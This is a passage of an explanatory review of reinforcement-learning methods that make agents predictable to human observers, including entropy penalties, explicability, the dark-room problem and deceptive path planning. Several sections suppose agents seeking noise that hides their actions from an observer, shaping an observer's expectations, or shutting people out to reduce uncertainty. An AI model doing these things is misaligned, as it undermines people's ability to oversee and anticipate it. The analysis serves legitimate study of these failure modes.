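The local entropy is awkward to use as a cost because it depends on the whole policy. At a junction, for example, it depends on how often the agent takes each exit. Jarne Ornia and colleagues replace it with a *surrogate entropy* that depends only on the state and the action (and has no connection with the surrogate reward of Explicable Policy Search):

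$$\tilde h(s,a) = -\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \log T(s' \mid s,a).$$

Suppose the drone tosses a coin to choose between the gap, where a gust hits it half the time, and the sheltered route, where no gust hits it. The three outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so the local entropy is 1.04 nats. The surrogate is 0.69 nats in the gap and zero on the sheltered route, which averages to 0.35 nats. The difference of 0.69 nats is the entropy of the coin toss, which the surrogate leaves out.

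The surrogate can never exceed the local entropy, and the two are equal when the policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. This is enough to prove the central theorem. Write $\tilde h(\pi)$ for the long-run average of the surrogate. A standard result guarantees that some deterministic policy $\hat\pi$ minimises this average. For any other policy $\pi$,

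$$\bar h(\hat\pi) = \tilde h(\hat\pi) \le \tilde h(\pi) \le \bar h(\pi).$$

So $\hat\pi$ also minimises the true entropy rate. The same argument works with the return included, so a deterministic policy that maximises return minus $k$ times the surrogate also maximises return minus $k$ times the true entropy rate. The theorem's guarantee does not extend to policies that randomise, which can minimise the surrogate and still be hard to forecast.

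This gap is widest in a deterministic environment, where every $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is either 0 or 1, so the surrogate is zero for every action and policy. For example, a robot might cross an empty room by one of 20 equally short paths, picked at random each morning. Its path has an entropy of $\log 20 \approx 3$ nats, but the surrogate penalty is zero, so PARL does not favour settling on one path. A designer could make the robot settle by switching off its randomness after training, but that would work equally well for an agent trained on reward alone, so PARL adds nothing in a deterministic environment.

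Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate is zero there and consider the separation useful. An agent that is still learning has to try different actions, and the surrogate allows this while discouraging the agent from entering places where the environment itself is uncertain. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly divides the entropy of a language-model agent's run into uncertainty about the agent's actions and uncertainty about what its tools and environment return, and PARL penalises only the second kind.

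### Learning the dynamics and updating the policy

The agent does not know $T$, so it has to estimate the surrogate from experience. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and stores the trajectory.
2. A neural network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. The program estimates the surrogate entropy from the network's squared prediction errors, and averages it over the trajectory to get the entropy rate.
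4. One value function estimates future reward and another estimates how much more entropy than average will follow from each action.
5. The policy's parameters $\theta$ move in the direction that raises return and lowers entropy: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(\nabla_\theta J - k \nabla_\theta \tilde h)$, where $J$ is the expected return and $\alpha$ the step size.

Any algorithm that improves a policy by following such gradients can use this update. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the update reaches a local maximum of the combined objective if the learned model is accurate enough and the value functions have a simple form.

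Step 3 assumes that the next state follows a bell curve around the prediction. The entropy of a bell curve grows with the logarithm of its variance, so large prediction errors imply high entropy. The reported entropy rates can be negative, unlike the entropy of a choice among separate options, because the entropy of a continuous quantity is calculated from probability density, which can exceed 1. If a robot's next position is equally likely to be anywhere in a stretch half a metre long, the density is 2 per metre and the entropy is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. In centimetres, the same stretch has an entropy of $\log 50 = 3.91$. A single value therefore means little, but the difference between two agents is informative if both are measured in the same units.

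When a transition is deterministic, its continuous entropy is minus infinity. To keep training stable, Jarne Ornia and colleagues penalise the variance instead of its logarithm, reasoning that the two rise and fall together. This is true of a single step but not of an average over several. A route whose two steps have variances of 0.01 and 1 has a higher average variance than a route with 0.3 at both steps, but a lower average log-variance (−2.30 against −1.20). An agent trained on variance would take the second route even though the first has the lower entropy rate.

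### Walking robots

The largest set of tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to make jointed bodies walk or run. The baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and PARL added the entropy term to it. For each setting, Jarne Ornia and colleagues trained ten agents and ran each 50 times. The table gives the average return of the deterministic version of each policy, with the entropy rate in brackets.

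| $k$ | Walker (two legs) | Ant (four legs) | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (PPO) | 3,145 (0.74) | 3,014 (0.52) | 5,192 (0.82) |
| 0.05 | 3,414 (−0.16) | 3,185 (0.27) | 5,116 (0.27) |
| 0.1 | 2,279 (−0.20) | 2,634 (−0.41) | 5,342 (0.11) |
| 0.25 | 1,794 (−1.51) | 1,612 (−4.77) | 5,687 (−0.37) |
| 0.5 | 1,212 (−1.98) | 1,218 (−6.44) | 4,463 (−0.97) |

At $k = 0.05$ the entropy rate fell for all three bodies with no clear loss of return. The returns varied by more than 1,000 points between runs, so the small gains in the table may be due to chance. At $k = 0.5$, Walker and Ant lost about 60% of their return. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe their agents as near-optimal "depending on the trade-off parameter", but for these two bodies that is true only at the smallest weights. The standard Ant task gives one point for each step the body stays upright, and at $k = 0.5$ the average run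 lasted 986 steps, so most of the 1,218 points came from staying upright. This suggests that the ants had largely stopped walking.

These results are puzzling given the theory, because MuJoCo is deterministic, so the true surrogate entropy is equally low for every policy. The agents must instead have reduced the errors of their own learned models by staying within a small range of movements that the models predicted well. The plotted trajectories fit this explanation, since they cluster much more tightly than PPO's. Staying within that range could still help an outside observer, who also has limited knowledge of how the body moves. But the models receive the agent's latest action as input, while a person watching would also have to guess it.

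Two small grid worlds with real randomness are a cleaner test. In one, a slippery floor made the agent spin at random on 35% of its steps unless it took a longer, dry path. In the other, the agent could either dodge moving obstacles or give up 5% of its reward to switch them off. PPO agents crossed the slippery floor and dodged the obstacles, while PARL agents consistently took the dry path and used the switch.

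### Driving on a highway

In the highway test, the agent drives among other cars. It earns reward for driving fast and loses reward for collisions, which end the episode.

| $k$ | Total reward | Steps per episode | Reward per step | Average speed | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (PPO) | 18.88 | 24.41 | 0.77 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
| 0.1 | 21.05 | 28.56 | 0.74 | 5.11 | −1.43 |
| 0.5 | 21.03 | 29.60 | 0.71 | 5.06 | −1.51 |
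| 1 | 20.89 | 29.61 | 0.71 | 5.05 | −1.51 |

The PARL cars slowed down and stopped overtaking. They earned less per step, but their episodes lasted about a fifth longer, so their total reward rose by about 11%. The reported entropy rate is an average log of squared prediction error, so its fall from −0.88 to −1.51 means the typical squared error shrank by nearly half. Almost all of this change had happened by $k = 0.1$.

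An agent that already earned the highest possible total reward could not earn more by pursuing a second aim. The PPO cars must therefore have been driving too fast to maximise their total reward, either because training had not found the best policy or because discounting gave late crashes too little weight. The highway result shows that a preference for low entropy can correct a policy that drives recklessly, but it tells us little about how much reward an agent that already drives well would lose by being more predictable. In a roundabout, the cars with the largest entropy weight sped up, so the method does not always slow cars down.

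### Limiting what the policy may observe

An older method gets similar driving from a different principle. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control* (RPC), limit how much information the policy may take from its observations. An encoder $\phi$ compresses each state into a summary $z$, and the policy sees only the summary. A second network, $m$, predicts the next summary from the current one and the action. The agent then maximises

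$$r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda \big[ \log m(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) - \log \phi(z_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}) \big].$$

On average, the bracketed term is the negative KL divergence between what the agent observes and what it had predicted. The agent is therefore penalised only for information it failed to predict. It can reduce this penalty by learning to predict better or by staying in situations that are easy to predict. Training adjusts $\lambda$ until the policy uses no more than a chosen number of bits.

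Earlier methods penalised the information used from each observation separately, without reducing the penalty when the agent predicted correctly. On a simulated walking task with a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, RPC achieved a return of 3,562. The best alternative, which used a recurrent network, achieved 1,978, and the simpler ones achieved about 530. In driving tests, the agent overtook fewer cars under tighter limits. It also kept more than 30 metres behind the car in front, because it needed more information per observation when another car was within 15 metres.

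Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that an agent acting only on its own predictions, without observations, would lose at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return and $C$ is the information used per episode. The bound is informative only for tiny budgets. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 0.3 bits per observation adds up to about 30 bits, which makes the bound several times larger than $R_{\max}$. In the experiments, however, RPC kept more of its reward than the alternatives did when the researchers hid a large share of the observations. Its policies also coped better with heavier bodies and slippery ground. Eysenbach and colleagues concede that policies on a small budget often earn less on the task they trained for, and think this limitation is probably unavoidable.

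An agent that uses little information can still be hard to predict. If it ignored its sensors and tossed a coin at every step, it would use no information, and nobody could predict its moves. In their own comparison, Jarne Ornia and colleagues measured higher entropy rates for RPC than for a version of PARL built on soft actor-critic (SAC). On Ant, the rates were 1.92 for RPC with 5 bits and −0.70 for PARL with $k = 1$, and PARL also earned slightly more return. But on Hopper, a one-legged body, RPC earned 2,457 and PARL 1,557. The researchers call the comparison qualitative because RPC does not aim for a low entropy rate. The comparison also leaves out plain SAC, so it can't show how much return either method gave up.

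### Rewarding simple sequences of actions

Later methods look at the actions themselves. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) rewards sequences that compress well, such as a regular alternation of "up" and "right". You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, train a network $q$ to guess each action and add the log-probability of the correct guess to the reward:

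$$r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha \log q(a_t \mid z_t, z_{t+1}, a_{t-1}).$$

On each of six simulated locomotion tasks, the agents from You et al. scored higher on average than plain SAC. The gap was smallest for a two-legged walker (972 against 962) and largest for a one-legged hopper (920 against 683). Their gaits looked more regular, and a standard file-compression program shrank recordings of them further than recordings of SAC, RPC or the 2023 method. On the walker, raising $\alpha$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 halved the size of the compressed files. You et al. report no scores for the larger value, so the effect of that extra regularity on reward is unknown.

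The network used by You and colleagues infers each action partly from the state that followed it. If two consecutive states reveal what the agent did in between, a good enough network will infer the action correctly even when the gait is erratic. But an observer who wants to step out of a robot's way sees only what has already happened. The compressed recordings are therefore better evidence of regular behaviour than the objective. The researchers suggest their method for robots that work with people but leave testing it there to future work. They add that some tasks, such as poker, require unpredictable play.

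Research on language-model agents has begun to measure the same quantity without training agents to reduce it. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) estimates the entropy, or uncertainty, of an agent's next action given its previous ones. For SWE-agent, a system that repairs software, the entropy was 2.16 bits with no context, 1.06 bits given the last action and 0.79 bits given the last three. Failed runs were about as predictable as successful ones, with a difference of less than 0.07 bits. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) proposes monitoring such figures while agents are in use, and interprets low entropy as a sign that an agent follows a narrow set of procedures.

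### The first encounter and the hundredth

Low-entropy methods and explicability methods are related, because an observer's average surprise is the entropy of the agent's behaviour plus that behaviour's divergence from what she expects. If she watched for long enough and learned perfectly, the divergence would shrink to zero, leaving only the entropy. Low-entropy methods are therefore designed for an ideal observer who has already learned how the agent behaves, while explicability methods are designed for someone new to it.

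The delivery robot example shows how much these observers can differ. Suppose a resident's initial expectation carries as much weight as ten remembered trips, one by the short route and nine by the familiar one, and she adds each new trip to the count. The table gives her average surprise in nats.

| Robot's habit | First trip | Tenth trip | Hundredth trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the short route | 2.30 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
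| Short route at random, one trip in ten | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Always the familiar route | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The robot that always takes the short route has zero entropy in its choice of route. It startles the observer at first, but by the hundredth trip she is used to it. A robot that picks routes with the probabilities she expects surprises her much less on the first trip, but it never gets easier to predict. The problem is worse when her expectation is vague. If she thinks both routes are equally likely and the robot tosses a coin, the divergence between its behaviour and her expectation is zero, yet she will guess wrong half the time however long she watches.

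An agent that always takes the same one of the 20 paths across the empty room has zero entropy, but a newcomer can't know which path it will take. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) instead measures how predictable each action is in the observer's model. In one of its mazes, the agent avoids an empty room because the observer couldn't predict its moves there.

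In *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020) assume that an agent's odd behaviour surprises people most the first time and less with repetition, so they discount later encounters. In a separate paper, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that surprise fades partly because the observer thinks of a new hypothesis that explains the behaviour. How quickly people get used to an odd agent is an empirical question, and neither paper measured it.

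*Familiarization to Robot Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) tested whether people get better at predicting a robot's motion by watching it move. Participants watched 13 videos of the robot HERB reaching for a bottle in different places. Before and after watching, they saw three possible motions for a given reach and picked the one they expected. When HERB moved fairly naturally, the share of correct answers rose from 62% to 77%. When it moved its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would, the share rose from 34% to 48%. Showing 21 or 29 videos instead of 13 did not help.

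HERB's planner followed a fixed rule, so an ideal observer could have learned to predict either style of motion. Real people did much worse. When the natural motion was among the options, slightly more people still chose it than chose the unnatural motion they had been watching. They had to generalise from one bottle position to another, which is harder than learning a single repeated route. But most robots also face varied situations, so a low entropy rate probably overstates how predictable an unnatural robot will become.

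Familiarity also affected how people behaved around the robot. Dragan and Srinivasa asked 16 people to stand as close to HERB as they could without being hit when it reached. After watching the videos, the participants stood about seven inches closer than before, and half were too close to be safe.

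## What goes wrong when predictability is the only goal?

As the trade-off weight grows, task reward counts for less, until the agent in effect pursues only predictability. Its behaviour then depends on how the designer scored predictability. An agent that minimises KL divergence from an observer's expectation tries to copy the behaviour she expects, while one that minimises entropy tries to make its own behaviour regular. Few designers would build either agent on purpose, but a real agent can come close to these extremes if the weight is too large or the task reward is weak. The extremes also show which way each score pushes an agent at ordinary weights.

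### Copying the observer's mistakes

An agent that only tries to match an observer's expectations tends to run into dangers she doesn't know about, because she expects it to act as if they weren't there. However, the dynamics term of the KL divergence gives the agent some reason to avoid these dangers. This term compares what really happens with what she thinks will happen, so it rises when a hidden danger has results she doesn't expect.

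Suppose a robot can cross a bridge or go round. The observer expects it to use the bridge nine times in ten, and thinks the bridge gives way once in a thousand crossings. It really gives way once in ten. The dynamics term for the bridge is

$$0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.001} + 0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{0.999} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

With no task reward, the robot's best probability of crossing is $0.9\,e^{-0.37} / (0.9\,e^{-0.37} + 0.1) \approx 0.86$, and it falls on about one trip in 12. If it had copied her choices, it would have fallen on one trip in 11. The protection would be much stronger if the bridge always gave way, because the term would be 6.9 nats and the robot would cross less than 1% of the time.

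Divergence measures how unexpected an outcome is, which is a poor substitute for how harmful it is. If the robot got splashed one time in ten instead of falling, and she thought a splash happened one time in a thousand, it would use the bridge exactly as often.

The experimental evidence comes from agents trained only on an observer's judgements. In Gong and Zhang's simulations, such an agent took the sandy path and got stuck. In their driving study, it braked on sleet and nearly hit the car in front. Gong and Zhang attribute the drivers' trust in their brakes to availability bias, the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of events that come easily to mind. If this explanation is right, asking more people would not help much, since most drivers have far more experience of dry roads than of sleet.

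Gong and Zhang conclude that a user's judgement should not replace the designer's reward, even if the agent could estimate that judgement perfectly. But the user's expectations can include information the designer left out, for example that a robot should not break the light bulbs to darken a room. An agent that only matches those expectations is protected from the dangers the user knows about, but is exposed to any she is unaware of.

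### Copying her uncertainty

An agent that exactly matches an observer's expectation also reproduces the uncertainty in it. For example, a robot starts at one end of a corridor, ten moves from its goal at the other. Each move takes it one square forward or back, but it can only move forward from the first square. It loses one point per move, so a step back loses it two points, one for the step and one for undoing it. The observer is noisily rational with parameter $\beta$.

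| $\beta$ | Probability she gives to a forward move | Average moves to the goal if the robot matches her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 13 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 10 |

If an observer has no idea which way a robot will move, the robot matches her expectations best by wandering at random, even when nobody holds a false belief. Its divergence is then zero, the best possible score, but it takes ten times as long as necessary and she can't predict any move after the first.

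The example assumes that she is uncertain about each move separately. She might instead believe that the robot has a fixed habit, such as always keeping to the left, but not know which habit it is. A robot that matched her distribution over whole trajectories would then pick one habit at random and stick to it. The usual formulation cannot represent this belief because it models her expectations as a policy that depends only on the current state. A robot that used her average probability of "left" at every step would weave from side to side, which she never expected.

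Maximising likelihood has the opposite fault, since it favours only the course the observer thinks most likely. This is an improvement in the corridor, where the robot goes straight to its goal for any $\beta$ above zero. The fault appears with a guard robot that can check one of three rooms each night. If the observer expects it in room A on 40% of nights and in each of the others on 30%, the likelihood-maximising robot checks room A every night, while the KL-minimising robot visits all three in the expected proportions. Copying the observer's uncertainty is therefore useful when the task calls for variety, but harmful when the uncertainty reflects her ignorance.

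### Does explicability draw agents towards noise?

Gong and Zhang expect their agent to prefer the more random parts of its environment, where its choices matter less. But by the chain rule for KL divergence, noise that the observer anticipates does not make the agent prefer those parts if she also sees its actions. In practice, the agent's preference depends on how the program scales two terms: a bonus for the entropy of the next state, and the log-probability the observer assigns to that state, which acts as a penalty in the surrogate reward.

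In the gap between two buildings, gusts hit the drone half the time. The table gives the bonus, the penalty and their sum in nats for this case, assuming the observer can see both the drone's actions and where it goes. The last column shows the sum if the program halves the surrogate when normalising it.

| How often she thinks gusts hit | Entropy bonus | Average $\log T_H$ | Sum | Sum with the surrogate halved |
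|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time (correct) | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.35 |
| One time in twenty | 0.69 | −1.52 | −0.83 | −0.07 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.69 | −1.20 | −0.51 | 0.09 |

When the terms are scaled correctly, their sum is a negative KL divergence, which is never positive, so noise cannot attract the agent in this way.

The attraction returns when the terms are on different scales, and in Gong and Zhang's implementation they are, because the program normalises the surrogate but leaves the entropy in nats. At $\lambda = 2.8$, the largest weight they used, the 0.35 nats in the first row would become a bonus of 0.97 points, almost enough to cancel the one-point charge for each step in their navigation tasks. Clipping adds to the problem. Doubling the spread of the drone's next position adds 0.69 nats of entropy in each dimension, however noisy it already was, whereas a clipped surrogate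 stops falling at its lower limit. Beyond some level of noise, more of it always pays. (If normalising enlarges the surrogate instead, the agent avoids noise that she had correctly anticipated.)

Noise can also lower the divergence when the observer sees only the agent's states. Gong and Zhang mention that the divergence should then cover only what she can observe, but they assume in their derivation that she sees everything. Suppose she expects a robot to steer left with probability 0.9, but its task reward leads it to steer right. On calm ground, it ends up on the side it steers towards 99% of the time, and the divergence is 2.15 nats. In a crosswind, it ends up on that side only 60% of the time, and the divergence is 0.07 nats, because she would often have expected to see it on the right anyway. If she could see the steering, the divergence would be 2.30 nats in both places.

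Gong and Zhang describe this effect, but it appears only when something pulls the agent away from what the human expects. A robot that pursued only predictability could steer left nine times in ten, as she expects, and score zero with or without the wind. The risk that an agent will seek out noise that hides its actions therefore comes from trading predictability against reward, rather than from pursuing predictability alone.

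Gong and Zhang did not test for either effect. A suitable experiment would offer the agent two routes that differ only in how noisy they are, and vary what the observer knows and sees.

### The dark room

Low-entropy methods push agents away from noise, whether or not people anticipate that noise. If an agent's only objective is to minimise entropy, its best plan is to go to a place where nothing unpredictable happens, if it can reach one, and stay there. The entropy rate is an average over an infinitely long run, so a finite journey adds nothing to it. For example, a drone with this objective would fly through any storm to reach a shed where it could stay forever.

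An agent that shuttles between two rooms on a fixed schedule has an entropy rate of zero, like one that stays still, because each position determines the next. It therefore incurs no penalty for repeating itself. When Jarne Ornia and colleagues trained walking robots with large entropy weights, the four-legged ones apparently stopped walking almost entirely.

Neuroscientists and philosophers call this the dark-room problem. It arose as an objection to the free-energy principle, neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things act to minimise surprise. The theory seems to predict that animals would find a dark, unchanging room and stay in it, but in fact they explore and play.

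Friston, Thornton and Clark discussed the dark-room objection in a 2012 paper written as a conversation, in which one speaker presents it as a dilemma. Suppose someone arrives at a football match and finds the players running round the edge of the pitch. This is surprising at a football match but not at an athletics meeting, so surprise depends on how the observer interprets the scene. If the theory allows any interpretation, it can describe any behaviour as minimising surprise, and it explains nothing. If it allows none, and surprise depends only on how varied the sensations are, the best plan is to stay in a dark room.

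Friston replies that the theory concerns $H(s \mid m)$, the average surprise given a model $m$ of what the creature normally encounters, rather than the entropy of sensations alone, $H(s)$, which is low in a dark room. A creature that expects a rich environment finds a dark room surprising and leaves, while cave-dwelling animals, which evolved to live in the dark, do not. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* adds that natural selection can build in some of these expectations, such as an aversion to dehydration.

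Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the objection. They pointed out that people dance, read poetry and ride rollercoasters, and sometimes seek surprise for its own sake. These activities are hard to explain as ways of reducing surprise, even in the long run. Two groups of defenders replied.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark appeal to a bias towards favourable predictions. A person predicts that she will be well fed, and when she gets hungry, she can make the prediction true by eating. But people also make gloomy predictions and don't usually act to fulfil them, so the theory needs to explain which predictions drive action. Van de Cruys and colleagues say this depends on a prediction's precision, roughly the confidence it carries. Some predictions about the body have high precision from birth, and others acquire it through habit or from other people.

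In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that to avoid surprise over a long period, an agent first needs to learn how its world works, so it should leave the dark room and explore, even if this surprises it more for a while. The quantity their agent minimises includes a term that rewards expected information. They accept that this may not explain rollercoasters or poetry in detail, but they regard the principle as a framework for producing testable hypotheses rather than a hypothesis. Klein, commenting on the exchange, sides with Sun and Firestone on motivation. He argues that a theory can fit all the behaviour and still be wrong about how brains produce it.

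Whether or not the theory is true of brains, the replies are useful as proposals for designing agents. The appeal to a model works well for explicability. If an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a cleaning robot will spend the morning in its dock, she is surprised by 4.6 nats when it does. To match her expectation, the robot would have to clean. The same reply does little to help with an agent that minimises entropy under a model learned from its own experience, because after enough mornings in the dock, the model predicts that the agent will be there.

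Building favourable predictions into an agent amounts to giving it a task reward. Seth and colleagues describe recasting goals and rewards as prior expectations. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* similarly uses built-in preferences to get an agent out of the dark room. It shows that an agent minimising free energy without preferences fits its model to its surroundings, and that it needs preferences to seek out good outcomes.

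Curiosity helps only while the agent still has something to learn. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an artificial agent that learns a model of its world. If the agent only preferred the transitions its model was surest of, it would stay in the region it already knew. It is therefore made more likely to choose actions from which it expects to learn more, which gets it out of that region. Once it has little left to learn, this incentive fades, and an agent with no other goal can return to the familiar region. While it is exploring, it is also harder for people to predict.

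### Useful behaviour in unstable worlds

The dark room assumes that the world stays quiet if the agent does nothing. Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, studied what happens when it doesn't. Their agent keeps a statistical model of the states it has seen so far in the current run and earns a reward equal to the log-probability of each new state:

$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t),$$

where $\theta_{t-1}$ describes the model before the new state arrives. The agent alternates between updating the model and improving its policy, and it receives no task reward.

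In Tetris, blocks pile up in constantly changing heaps unless the player clears them. The most familiar board an agent can maintain is a nearly empty one, so it learns to clear rows. In the shooting game Doom, it learns to avoid fireballs. A simulated humanoid learns to keep its balance, because repeated falls would put its body in many unfamiliar states. In a static world, seeking familiar states leads to trivial behaviour.

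SMiRL and the entropy rate also favour different behaviour. Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that SMiRL penalises an agent for visiting a wide range of states, even if it visits them in a perfectly regular order. An agent that alternates between two rooms has an entropy rate of zero, but the entropy of its location is 0.69 nats, so SMiRL would reward it more for staying in one room. The entropy rate is the better measure for a person watching a patrol robot, since she can learn its schedule.

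*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares agents that minimise surprise with agents that maximise it. In a maze where nothing moved, the surprise-maximising agent explored and found the goal, while the surprise-minimising agent had no reason to explore. In a world full of randomly moving butterflies, the surprise-minimising agent caught the butterflies, which made its surroundings calmer, while the surprise-maximising agent caught none. The paper therefore proposes an agent that learns to choose whichever aim changes entropy more, compared with acting at random. Its choice still depended on the size of the butterfly world. On a small grid, both aims gave it about equal control over entropy, and it settled on maximising surprise.

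These experiments show that minimising surprise can produce competent behaviour without a task reward. They work because what the designers count as success happens to keep the environment predictable. In Tetris, for example, clearing rows both scores points and keeps the board familiar. Nothing in the objective ensures that this will hold in other tasks.

In the roundabout test by Jarne Ornia and colleagues, the driving agent with the lowest entropy rate, −2.13, earned the lowest total reward, 17.99, even though it still received task reward alongside the entropy penalty. It also had the highest average speed, 3.75. The other agents averaged speeds of 2.65 to 3.09 and earned between 22.53 and 29.26. Rewards varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.34 for the fastest agent, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

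Jarne Ornia and colleagues explain that the agents cross the roundabout as fast as possible because it is the main source of complexity. A faster crossing would lower the average entropy per step. For example, if every step in the roundabout adds one nat of entropy and the road beyond it adds none, a car that spends 10 of its 40 steps in the roundabout averages 0.25 nats per step, and one that spends only 5 averages half that. The fastest agent's runs were also the shortest, averaging 23 steps compared with 27 to 33 for the others. A collision ends the run in this simulator, so the short runs may mean that this agent crashed more often. The penalty probably made it less cautious, although the same penalty made the highway cars more cautious.

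### Changing the observer or the world

So far, the agent has changed only its own behaviour. It could also become more predictable by making the observer better at predicting it, or by making the world simpler.

*Predictors as Agents*, an online essay, makes a related argument about systems that only predict. It describes a hypothetical system that learns to forecast the video from a camera in an AI laboratory, where the staff read its forecasts and act on them. Bob, who works there, suspects that his colleague Alice is plotting against him. If the system forecasts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him, he makes peace, and she supports him. Either forecast comes true because he reads it. The essay argues that the system would favour the forecast that led to the more predictable future, and so would begin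 to steer events without anyone intending it.

The author later noted that this is wrong. Suppose the system gives one self-fulfilling future a probability of 70% and the other 30%. The two futures then happen at those frequencies, and training adjusts the forecasts to match them. Training may make the system better at predicting the details of each future, but it does not move probability towards the easier one.

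The correction relies on supervised training, which fits forecasts to whatever happened. Reinforcement learning instead makes actions more common if they led to high reward, so the correction doesn't protect an agent rewarded for being predictable to a particular person. If her expectations change as she watches the agent, and its training covers a long enough period to include that change, it can get more reward by teaching her what to expect.

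Whether the resident's expectations change could greatly affect which route the delivery robot prefers. Suppose its penalty is $\lambda$ times her surprise at each trip. If her expectations never changed, the robot would prefer the short route only for $\lambda$ below 0.91. But if she adds each new trip to the ten she starts with, 100 short trips surprise her by 29.1 nats in total, and 100 familiar trips by 2.5 nats. The short route earns 2 more per trip, or 200 in all, so a robot that planned for all 100 trips would prefer it for $\lambda$ below 7.5.

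The result here is harmless, and arguably good, because the resident ends up with an accurate picture of a robot that does its job well. But the robot would have the same incentive to teach her a simple, rigid routine that served her badly. It could also get more reward by keeping her away from anything that might make her doubt her predictions.

Most of the methods described so far do not create this incentive, because they treat the observer's model as fixed. Gong and Zhang's program refits the surrogate as new answers come in, so the observer's answers could drift towards what she has been seeing. But each policy update takes the current surrogate as given and does not plan for the drift. SMiRL is an exception because its agent's policy takes the state of its own model as an input, so the agent can accept a surprise now if it makes later states more familiar. But the "observer" in SMiRL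 is part of the agent, and no experiment has shown an agent doing this to a person.

There is better evidence that agents will change their environment to make it more predictable. Jarne Ornia and colleagues' agents did this by switching off the moving obstacles in a grid world. This was the intended solution, and it affected nobody. In a home or a warehouse, though, people are often the least predictable things around a robot. If the robot's state includes their positions, their movements add to the entropy it is penalised for, and it could reduce that entropy by keeping away from them or shutting a door. Penalising only the entropy of the robot's own position would weaken this incentive but not remove it, because the robot often has to move out of people's way.

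### Being predictable to an adversary

If a robot's owner can anticipate what it will do, a thief may be able to as well. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a van that carries cash through a city. Earlier planners for such vehicles hid the destination by choosing an ambiguous route, but their designers assumed that the adversary never learned.

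Cao, Xu and colleagues simulated an adversary that learns from earlier trips, over a series of 400. On each trip, an agent crosses a grid of 49 × 49 or 100 × 100 squares towards one of five possible goals. The adversary is a neural network trained beforehand on honest routes. It receives roughly the first half of the trip and outputs a probability for each goal. It then receives the true goal and the whole route, and updates itself.

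An older planner with a largely fixed deceptive route did well at first, because the adversary had never seen deception, but the adversary soon learned to recognise the route. An agent that adjusted its policy after every trip also lost its advantage, because the adversary had always changed again by the time the agent responded. The researchers' method also adjusts the policy from which these updates start, to allow for how the adversary will learn. It kept the probability that the adversary assigned to the true goal lowest throughout, though its routes were slightly longer. In another test, simulated pirates chased the agent towards the goal that the adversary thought most likely. They caught every kind of agent more often as the adversary gained experience, but they caught the agent using the researchers' method least often.

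The adversary in these tests learns the full route and the true goal after every trip, an advantage a real thief might not have. The deceptive agent also has an advantage, because it sees the adversary's forecasts. The experiment is still good evidence that a fixed habit becomes a weakness under repeated observation, even if the habit began as a way of hiding. An agent with a low entropy rate has this kind of habit, which an adversary can learn.

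Friends and adversaries may also watch a robot at the same time. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) plan for observers who each see part of a flat, open area. Every observer has a "motive" between −1 and 1, and the planner looks for a path that is legible to those with positive motives and illegible to the others. They use the legibility score that Dragan and colleagues introduced. The robot can deceive a hostile observer by heading for a decoy goal first, or stay out of sight.

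The table gives some of their legibility scores. The planner is trying to raise the friendly observer's score and lower the hostile one's.

| What the observers can see | Path | Friendly observer | Hostile observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hostile observer only | Straight line | – | 0.44 |
| | Decoy | – | 0.27 |
| | Out of sight | – | 0 |
| Views partly overlap | Straight line | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| | Decoy | 0.54 | 0.29 |
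| | Out of hostile sight | 0.54 | 0 |
| Friendly view lies inside hostile view (motives 1 and −0.25) | Straight line | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| | Decoy | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Hostile view lies inside friendly view (motives 0.25 and −1) | Straight line | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| | Decoy | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The robot did very well on both counts when it could pass through the friendly observer's view and avoid the hostile one's. When one view lay inside the other, the two scores rose and fell together, which is almost unavoidable because both observers use the same formula and see nearly the same movement.

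The planner also did worse than a straight line when the friendly observer mattered more. Adding legibility to the friendly observer and illegibility to the hostile one, weighted by the observers' motives, gives about 0.57 for the straight line and 0.54 for the planned path. Yammanuru and colleagues acknowledge that their search needs careful tuning. They tested only simulated observers who do not learn, and warn that an observer who sees the same trick repeatedly may come to recognise it.

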